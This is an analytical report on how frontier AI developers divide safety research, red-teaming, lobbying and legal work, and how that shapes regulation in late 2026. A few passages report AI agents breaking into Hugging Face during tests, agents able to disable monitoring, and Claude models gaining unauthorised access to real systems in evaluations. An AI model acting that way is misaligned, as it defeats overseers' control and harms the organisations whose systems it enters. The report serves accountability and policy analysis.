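# Safety research and lobbying inside frontier AI companies

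## The parts of an AI company that deal with safety and regulation

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies employ people to study how their models could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or breaking into computer systems. They also employ lobbyists, lawyers and salespeople, whose work deals with the same dangers in other ways. Legislators get much of their knowledge about the newest models from the companies their laws would regulate.

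When a company both researches a danger and lobbies over the rules for it, it can be hard for outsiders to know what to believe. During one week before the November 2026 US elections, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that colleagues there thought AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later, the company announced that it had stopped a series of attempts to develop biological weapons with its models. Democrats immediately called for regulation. Anthropic had also given $40 million that year to Public First Action, a political group that favours regulating AI. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* considered whether the resignation was a cry for help, a personal-branding stunt or a marketing gimmick, and concluded that it was impossible to say.

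Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accused the industry's pessimists of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Both men could be right about motive and the models could still be dangerous. A company's interests are decent evidence about whether its preferred rule is a good one, but weaker evidence about whether the danger exists. They matter to the second question mostly because outsiders tend to see the results that a company chose to publish.

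### Five functions

AI companies divide safety and regulatory work among departments in different ways, and one person may do several kinds of it, so this section describes the work by function.

Technical safety researchers study why models misbehave and how to prevent it. They produce papers, training methods and tools for monitoring models. The colleagues who train the models are the first to use this work, though rival labs and academics also read the papers. The work is judged by a roughly scientific standard, which is whether the method works and other people can get it to work, and finding that out can take years.

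Before a new model launches, testers check whether it can do particular dangerous things, and a red team, a group that tries to make the system cause harm or fail, looks for ways around its safeguards. Executives use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. The company wants testers to find problems before customers do, but it also wants them to finish on time, and these goals conflict whenever a result needs further checking.

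A safety framework should connect those results to a decision. The framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, requires a large developer's framework to cover certain subjects. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists them as including risk assessment, mitigation, deployment decisions, outside evaluation, incident response and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A framework constrains executives a little if it sets a clear threshold, but not if it promises only appropriate measures.

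Public policy staff and lobbyists write comments on bills, brief officials and propose wording. Legislators and regulators use this material, often because they have few technical staff. The employer judges the work by whether a bill passes, stalls or is weakened. It does not directly reward lobbyists for estimating risk accurately, although officials stop listening to people they have caught exaggerating.

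Lawyers review public statements, prepare the filings that regulators require and defend the company in court. Executives and directors rely on their advice, and regulators and judges read their filings. Lawyers succeed largely by avoiding outcomes such as fines and lost suits. They are now also heavily involved in safety work. The National Law Review guide assigns responsibility for the safety framework jointly to model safety, engineering, security, legal and management staff, and assigns incident reports to much the same group.

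Sales and communications staff present the company's work on safety and regulation in pitches, blog posts, interviews and answers to customers' security questions. Their audience is customers, investors and reporters, and their work is judged by its effect on revenue and reputation.

### One test result, followed through the company

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in six weeks. Testers ask two groups of novices to plan a dangerous piece of biological work, one group with the model and the other with only a search engine. The group with the model does far better, and outside biologists conclude that it supplied steps the novices would not have found. Real laws and bills are relevant to this hypothetical case.

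Safety researchers first check whether the result could have another explanation, such as one group knowing more biology or the graders being generous. The result holds up, and under its framework the company cannot release a model at this level without stronger safeguards. The researchers build a filter for such requests, and the red team spends weeks trying to get past it. This delays the launch by two months, during which customers wait and a rival may launch first.

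The company's policy staff hear about the test result the same week. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, so that reviewers could look for capabilities that assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The test result is a very strong argument for the bill, but a lobbyist can also use it to argue against the bill. The lobbyist can tell a committee that the company found the problem by itself, fixed it and paid for the delay, and that a compulsory 30-day review, with a possible 30-day extension, would only slow things down. The company's goals determine which argument the committee hears.

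A company's lawyers treat a worrying test result as a dated record of what the company knew. New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the routes that count, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A worrying test result does not by itself establish such a risk, and it is not necessarily a "critical safety incident" that the company must report, since that term has its own statutory conditions. The record helps the company's defence if the company followed its framework, but it is probably the best evidence against the company if it launched the model anyway.

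California is already using this kind of evidence. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and to its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), answered that every major lab has identified this challenge and that the company has published detailed technical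 and independent reports. A real drawback of treating safety research as evidence is that lawyers might want researchers to write less down, but a rule that a company's own knowledge could never count against it would be worse.

The sales staff get the finding last, in its most reassuring form. They can tell a hospital group that the company looked for biological misuse, found some and delayed the launch until it had a fix. They can also use the finding to advertise the model's ability, since a system that can help with dangerous biology can presumably help with drug research.

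Something similar happened with cybersecurity in 2026. Anthropic had given about 50 companies a preview of its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding ways to exploit software flaws. The White House opposed extending access to 120 companies, partly on security grounds, and began discussing government review of new models, an idea its own officials had mocked a year earlier. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and other officials were trying to spread it through the government. This account comes from Platformer, whose columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic. The model's hacking ability thus limited its release, influenced federal policy and attracted government users. All this could have happened without anyone at Anthropic planning it, and the agency's use of Mythos is strong evidence that the model's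 abilities were not just hype.

### Promises and the charge of capture

A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law required when the company made it. The Biden administration brokered a set of them in 2023. The current example is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. In it, six companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories did not support writing these controls into law immediately, saying only that it might make sense "over time". President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

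The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much harder for them to check whether the auditor sees anything important.

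Legislators can also make voluntary safety commitments legally binding. Companies first published safety frameworks by choice, but California now requires them. From January, if a large developer breaks its own framework, New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This puts some pressure on companies to keep their commitments, but it also gives careful companies a reason to promise less.

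Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In the classic statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industry acquires regulation, and that regulation is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes this while arguing against most new technology-specific law. A few large firms stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule and organise to get it, while the cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that they don't organise to oppose it. Regulators who lack expertise also have to rely on the industry for it.

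Some of those conditions clearly hold in AI. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials at the White House in August 2026 about federal testing rules the government had not published, and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. The European Commission's AI Office, which polices the most advanced models, has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*).

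Involvement in policymaking is still short of regulatory capture, and the state laws fit poorly with the "moat" theory that big AI companies design regulation to hold back start-ups. New York's heaviest duties fall only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California uses the same thresholds. Stronger evidence of capture would be rules that are mild enough for the large firms to accept and that displace stricter ones. So the fight over preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject, matters as much as the content of any one law.

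### The rules at stake in late 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as summarised in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version in March 2026. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A new state office has already opened a portal where large developers must register. Private parties cannot sue under the Act, so enforcement rests with the state. Illinois's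 SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, adds independent audits.

The European Union's AI Act applies more widely. It covers every provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies many different tools. Each must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, must also notify the European Commission and keep the models safe and secure, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains. They must address risks including biological incidents and loss of control. These duties began in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could enforce the duties only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections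 and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first information requests in late August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients.

US federal testing is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and a framework under which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so the hypothetical biology result would not bring a model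 within the scheme. Officials finalised the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

No federal statute overrides the state laws, although there have been federal attempts to block them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already displace some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

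The current federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require risk plans, incident reports and outside review nationally. The July text would also bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers in those areas. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released an outline that would make the bill a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Trahan may go ahead alone. Under her version, somebody would still have to decide whether New York's 72-hour deadline or Illinois's audits count as stricter than the federal requirements.

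## Where safety teams sit and whom they answer to

Safety researchers at frontier developers ultimately report to an executive with other responsibilities. At one company this executive runs research and wants to train the next model on time, while at another the executive deals with governments. A dual-function team is a team or reporting line that both studies AI risks and helps the company influence rules, reputation or markets. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had such teams, and both rearranged their safety work in 2026.

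### What a manager controls

Reporting lines shape safety research by determining who chooses the questions, approves publication, controls budgets and promotions, and can stop a launch. One executive may hold all four powers, or the company may divide them among several people.

An executive who works mostly with government officials will probably ask for tests on weapons and hacking, since officials worry about those. An executive in charge of training models may care more about why the latest model ignores instructions. Both can commission good studies, but the company will still end up knowing much more about one danger than the other.

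A company that controls which studies its researchers publish can mislead readers even when every paper is honest. Suppose its economists run ten sound studies of AI and jobs, and six find little effect while four find job losses. If the company publishes all six studies that found little effect but only one that found losses, readers see a ratio of six to one instead of six to four.

An executive can also discourage a paper without having any formal right to approve it. Fortune (2024) recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, berated Helen Toner over a safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was then a board member whose job included overseeing Altman, and a junior researcher would have much less protection.

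Companies can also influence safety research more slowly, through budgets and promotions. Researchers may drop a subject without being told to if the people who work on it never get promoted. Safety researchers also need computing power, which the teams training new models want too. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, it pledged the team 20 percent of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

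Someone more senior than the people running the tests usually has the power to stop a launch. Testers who find a problem can influence the decision by writing an alarming memo, but they can't veto the launch if an executive can overrule them.

### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Logan Graham, who had spent two years advising the British prime minister on science and technology, helped found Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in 2022 and leads it. By September 2025 it had about 15 researchers. They tested how people might misuse Anthropic's models in biology and cybersecurity, and what the models could do on their own, paying particular attention to national security, as Goldman reported in *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025). The team was meant to protect people outside Anthropic from the company's own products, unlike an ordinary security red team, which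 attacks a company's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

Anthropic put the team in its policy division, under Jack Clark, a co-founder who had led policy work at OpenAI. The company's other safety and security teams answered to technical leaders. One of them, the safeguards team, worked on getting Claude, Anthropic's model, to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

The red team also had explicit instructions to publicise its findings, and Graham knew of no other team with the same job. In August 2025 the red team launched a blog called Red. That month Keane Lucas, one of its researchers, spoke at DEF CON, a large hackers' convention in Las Vegas, about how Claude had beaten many human competitors in hacking contests. He argued that defenders needed to start using the same tools. Dan Lahav, whose company has tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Goldman that the team's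 members had to be serious AI scientists who could also explain their results clearly.

The team ran thousands of these tests, and Anthropic also used the results to decide when to tighten controls under its safety framework, the responsible scaling policy. In 2025 the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. The company strengthened security against theft of the model's weights and added safeguards to block questions about building chemical or nuclear weapons.

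Clark told Goldman that putting the red team under policy was a "very intentional decision", because its evidence was supposed to guide both the company and public debate. Anthropic's submissions to the White House had forecast really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027, and Clark said this forecast came directly from the kind of tests the red team was running. He argued that developers couldn't game those tests because they were unpublished. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it also prevents officials who read the submissions from checking the scores.

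Clark said he expected the team's work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI, but that the main purpose was to learn about safety.

The outside experts Goldman interviewed mostly saw the placement as useful to Anthropic. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department official who has also worked in defence technology, said that companies known for safety and transparency help shape the rules and get access to the most valuable government work. Jen Weedon, a lecturer at Columbia University who researches how best to red-team AI systems, said that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. In her view, putting this one under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, and it showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, thought the real test was whether the company would put its business second when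 its policy team raised a legitimate national security concern. That would depend on who was running Anthropic at the time, and Lin said nobody could know yet.

Clark's arrangement had the advantage of keeping the testers outside the part of the company that trains models, so they did not report to a research chief who might be in a hurry. But their boss could make more use of a frightening result than a dull one.

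The team did publish some dull results. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, tested whether Anthropic's models could reveal sensitive nuclear information and found that they could not. Lucas's talk also covered Claude's failures, such as inventing the secret codes that contestants are supposed to steal. These examples are modest evidence that the team wasn't suppressing reassuring results.

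The team's choice of subjects is harder to defend. It concentrated on national security, which policymakers in Washington pay attention to, while some critics wanted more attention to present harms such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or repeat stereotypes. Anthropic's safeguards team included people working on self-harm, but they weren't the ones instructed to make their findings public.

### The Anthropic Institute

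In March 2026 Anthropic moved the red team into a new internal research body, the Anthropic Institute, along with the Societal Impacts group, which studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research group, which tracks AI's effect on jobs. Clark took charge of the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Public policy became a separate organisation under Sarah Heck, who had been the company's head of external affairs and had earlier worked at the payments company Stripe and on the White House National Security Council staff. Heck's team was due to get the company's first Washington office that spring.

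The Institute started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The Institute has also begun forecasting AI progress and studying how powerful AI will interact with the law. Its early recruits included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's economic and social effects at OpenAI.

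The change separated two jobs Clark had held at once, so the person responsible for results on legislation no longer manages the people who run the tests. If the red team finds something awkward for Anthropic's position on a bill, Heck can object, but presumably as a colleague and not as the team's boss.

The researchers themselves stayed involved in policy. In July 2026 Graham publicly called for industry-wide safety standards, as Revell reported in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (2026). In September Clark argued for common standards and outside scrutiny in NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), and said the United States should restrict exports of powerful computer chips. Export controls are among the subjects Anthropic assigned to Heck's team in March, so the heads of research and policy are publicly pushing for the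 same thing on this question. Clark also sits on an AI commission of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark* gives his Institute title.

The team still describes its job in similar terms. In November 2026, on its web page, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, it promised evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry, and included a heading about "bridging research and policy". The Institute was also hiring a small staff of analysts, partly to publicize its work. When Anthropic announced the Institute, it promised candid reporting but did not name anyone who would approve the Institute's publications or set its budget.

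It would be odd to forbid researchers from talking to legislators, who badly need advice from people who understand the models. It matters more whether the Institute can publish findings that hurt the company. It has some record of doing so. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* under the red team's name, disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. That was embarrassing, although a story about AI escaping its tests also supports the company's case for regulation. It would be harder to publish strong evidence that some danger is much smaller than Anthropic has been telling legislators.

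The Institute does not run all of Anthropic's safety tests. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a separate team that trains Claude to be honest and harmless and tests whether it stays that way. That team has published its own assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. Having two groups in different parts of the company look at the same kind of failure is a useful check, as long as both can publish.

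### OpenAI's economists

At OpenAI, the clearest case of research and lobbying sharing a reporting line involved economists. Until October 2024 they belonged to the AGI Readiness group (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks). Its leader, Miles Brundage, then resigned, and OpenAI broke the group up. The economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, Fortune reported. By late 2025 Chatterji was reporting to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane had made his name in political damage control, first for Bill Clinton and later for companies such as Airbnb.

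Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher on the team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which also draws on WIRED. Other outlets turned this tension into a stronger complaint. Gizmodo described the team as already "pretty much" working as an advocacy arm, and Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* describes it as acting as a propaganda arm.

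WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had left, and that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on harms such as job losses. An economist who had worked with the company said anonymously that it was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology. The examples cited were a September 2025 report on how people use ChatGPT and a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

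OpenAI denied suppressing anything. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's complaint in a message to staff, writing that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but was also "an actor in the world", so people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. Landymore adds that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research.

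The public evidence doesn't prove suppression. Nobody in these accounts names a study that OpenAI blocked, and a company can publish a positive finding because it is true. Friedlander's reply doesn't settle the matter, since a research team can grow while its negative findings go unpublished. Kwon's message is more revealing. Wanting a company to help with the problems it causes is reasonable, but it gives an executive a standing reason to hold back a finding about job losses until there is a solution to announce with it, and some job losses may never have one.

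Anthropic's economists work under Clark. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has warned repeatedly that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work, which eWeek contrasts with OpenAI's caution. This contrast is weak evidence of how free either group of economists is, because gloomy forecasts support Anthropic's argument for regulation about as well as productivity gains support OpenAI's argument for adoption. A policy chief can push research towards alarm or reassurance, depending on what the company is asking governments for.

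Moving the economists would not remove every obstacle to publishing. Brundage had complained of constraints before the team moved under Chatterji. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people were reviewing its output from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on everything he thought important. A company that prominent would probably be nervous about its researchers' papers wherever in the company the researchers worked.

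### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work repeatedly in 2026. In February it closed its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The team's job differed from that of Superalignment, which worked on how to control very capable systems, although TNW calls Mission Alignment its successor. Closing Mission Alignment probably affected launches less than the changes that followed.

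The Information reported that Altman told staff in March he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. In July OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. She had been head of alignment and a vice president of research, and became vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would replace him in the interim, under Glaese. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke among several senior safety staff who left that summer.

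Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave two reasons for the July change. He said OpenAI was training models much faster and leaving less time before each release, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to TNW, critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay a product.

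Both sides have a point, because one is concerned with safety researchers' influence over a model's development and the other with their freedom to object. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model will hear about its problems sooner and ask better questions. They may also get changes made months before launch, when changes are easier to make. However, their pay and promotion depend on managers who are also responsible for producing the next model. A separate safety department can object more freely, but it may learn about problems too late.

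The argument intensified in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The news came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays that OpenAI described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before selling shares to the public.

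OpenAI then said it had not disbanded the team. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). OpenAI gave the same answer in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

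Both accounts say that senior people handle different subjects, which TNW notes nobody disputes. They differ over whether those people still make up a team. OpenAI's description names Jain as the person with an overview but does not mention a new head of Preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February for that job, stayed at the company but moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI probably still does the preparedness work, but it has lost an executive whose only job was that work.

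TNW also argues for spreading safety work across departments. Warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and many security departments have moved their analysts closer to the engineers for that reason. The drawback is that when a model turns out to be dangerous, several people in different departments are harder to hold to account than one named team.

Researchers' freedom to talk to outside experts has also become contentious. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach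 of trust'*).

### Strategic Futures

While it was moving safety into research, OpenAI also set up Strategic Futures, a team that Dean Ball said would work on frontier AI policy and internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, joined on 6 July 2026 to lead it. According to *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the team reports to Kwon, the executive who answered Cunningham, and its subjects include catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, and jobs. It may draft proposals for legislation, and it also works on OpenAI's own governance with technical staff, the lawyers, the Preparedness team and the policy staff in Global Affairs.

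Ball reasons that AI companies will likely shape, or even make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI. If so, it makes sense for one team to think about laws and internal rules together. People who know how testing works inside a company are likely to write a better proposal for a national testing law, but they might also be tempted to require whatever OpenAI already does.

OpenAI's job notice *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* describes the team somewhat differently. It lists the team under Global Affairs, Lehane's department in 2025, and calls it an internal think tank on the long-term effects of AI. It does not mention internal governance among the team's tasks. A heading on a careers page is weak evidence about who reports to whom, and Ball's account is more specific, so for now it seems more likely that the team reports to Kwon. Both descriptions of the work can be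 true of a small team that is still deciding what to do.

According to the job notice, the successful applicant will coordinate "internal review and approval processes" for the team's research, presentations and other public work. But Ball says that nobody at OpenAI will approve in advance what he writes in his newsletter, on X or in his forthcoming book, apart from limits on subjects such as lawsuits and confidential plans. He made this independence a condition of taking the job, but his staff do not seem to have it.

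### Who can stop a launch

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

The 2025 framework did not name the advisory group's members, according to the newsletter Obsolete, though a spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal was running it. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it was making the board committee an independent oversight committee, with Zico Kolter as chair. The committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, an article on the Dutch technology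 site Tweakers.

In November 2026 OpenAI described a stricter process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before outsiders get it. But its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is vague about who decides. Under it, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. "May" could mean that the group sees every difficult case or only the ones executives choose to send.

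The safety staff clearly have some influence after the July merger. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that researchers raised in testing, and Jain explained the reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The decision shows that safety staff under a research executive can win an argument about a launch, but it isn't evidence of what happens when leadership disagrees with them.

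Goldman describes a red team at Anthropic whose results can trigger stricter safeguards. This gives the team real power if the company follows its framework, but she does not describe a veto.

Google DeepMind also runs safety evaluations of its models. Goldman described its red team as closer to technical security and research, like OpenAI's, which made Anthropic the exception in 2025. That position should make it easier to fix what testers find, and it gives policy staff less say over which questions the testers ask. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose policies set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises to act. When a model reaches a threshold, executives have to decide what to do, and the reporting line affects who takes part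 in that decision.

The table compares the arrangements as of late 2026, unless it gives an earlier date. "Probably" marks an inference from the reporting line.

| Power | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | OpenAI's safety teams | OpenAI's economists and Strategic Futures | Google DeepMind's red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the questions | Probably Graham and Clark. Clark ran policy until March 2026 and now runs the Institute | Probably Jain and Glaese, within research | Probably Chatterji, under Lehane in 2025, for the economists. Ball, under Kwon, for Strategic Futures | Close to technical security and research in 2025; Goldman names no executive |
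| Approving publication | The team has a mandate to publicise. Anthropic named no approver when it launched the Institute | OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information are clear; three fired researchers asked for clearer rules on outside work | Strategic Futures needs internal approval. Cunningham complained of a pull towards advocacy | Goldman does not say |
| Budget and promotion | Probably Clark | Probably Glaese | Probably the same executives who set the questions | Goldman does not say |
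| Stopping a launch | Test results can trigger stricter safeguards; no veto reported | The advisory group recommends, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees and can delay | No role reported | The company's policy sets capability thresholds; Goldman does not say who decides |

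## How safety research influences the rules

Executives who choose what a safety team studies also affect the law, because legislators often start from tests and policies that companies already use. This is a form of agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider at all, and it can happen without lobbying. If every large developer measures danger the same way, an official with a small staff and a deadline will probably write that method into the rule.

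### From a company's test to a state law

A company starts by deciding which dangers to look for. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on models that act on their own. A company can hope to manage these dangers with tests and filters while it keeps selling the same product, but it can't manage job losses that way. The choice of dangers isn't evidence of bad faith, since many people outside the companies worry about the same ones.

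The company then builds a test, and small design choices can change the result. Its testers decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, what to compare it with and what score counts as alarming. In the hypothetical biology test, the novices who used the model did far better than those with a search engine, but they might have done only slightly better than novices with last year's model. A company in a hurry to launch will prefer the second comparison, and it can defend that choice on respectable technical grounds.

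Once officials accept the test, critics have to argue about its details, which the company knows best. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, quote a former congressional staffer who said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds". The staffer compared this to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

The company also decides which results to publish. One expert told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers still released such details. Another said that firms share selected examples of their own responsible behaviour. This makes regulation look less necessary and gives regulators their idea of good practice.

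When officials want advice about a test, the people who understand it best usually work for the company that built it. Industry also funds some technical posts inside government. According to the former staffer, congressional offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because of industry influence, or because people who understand the technology notice when a bill won't work.

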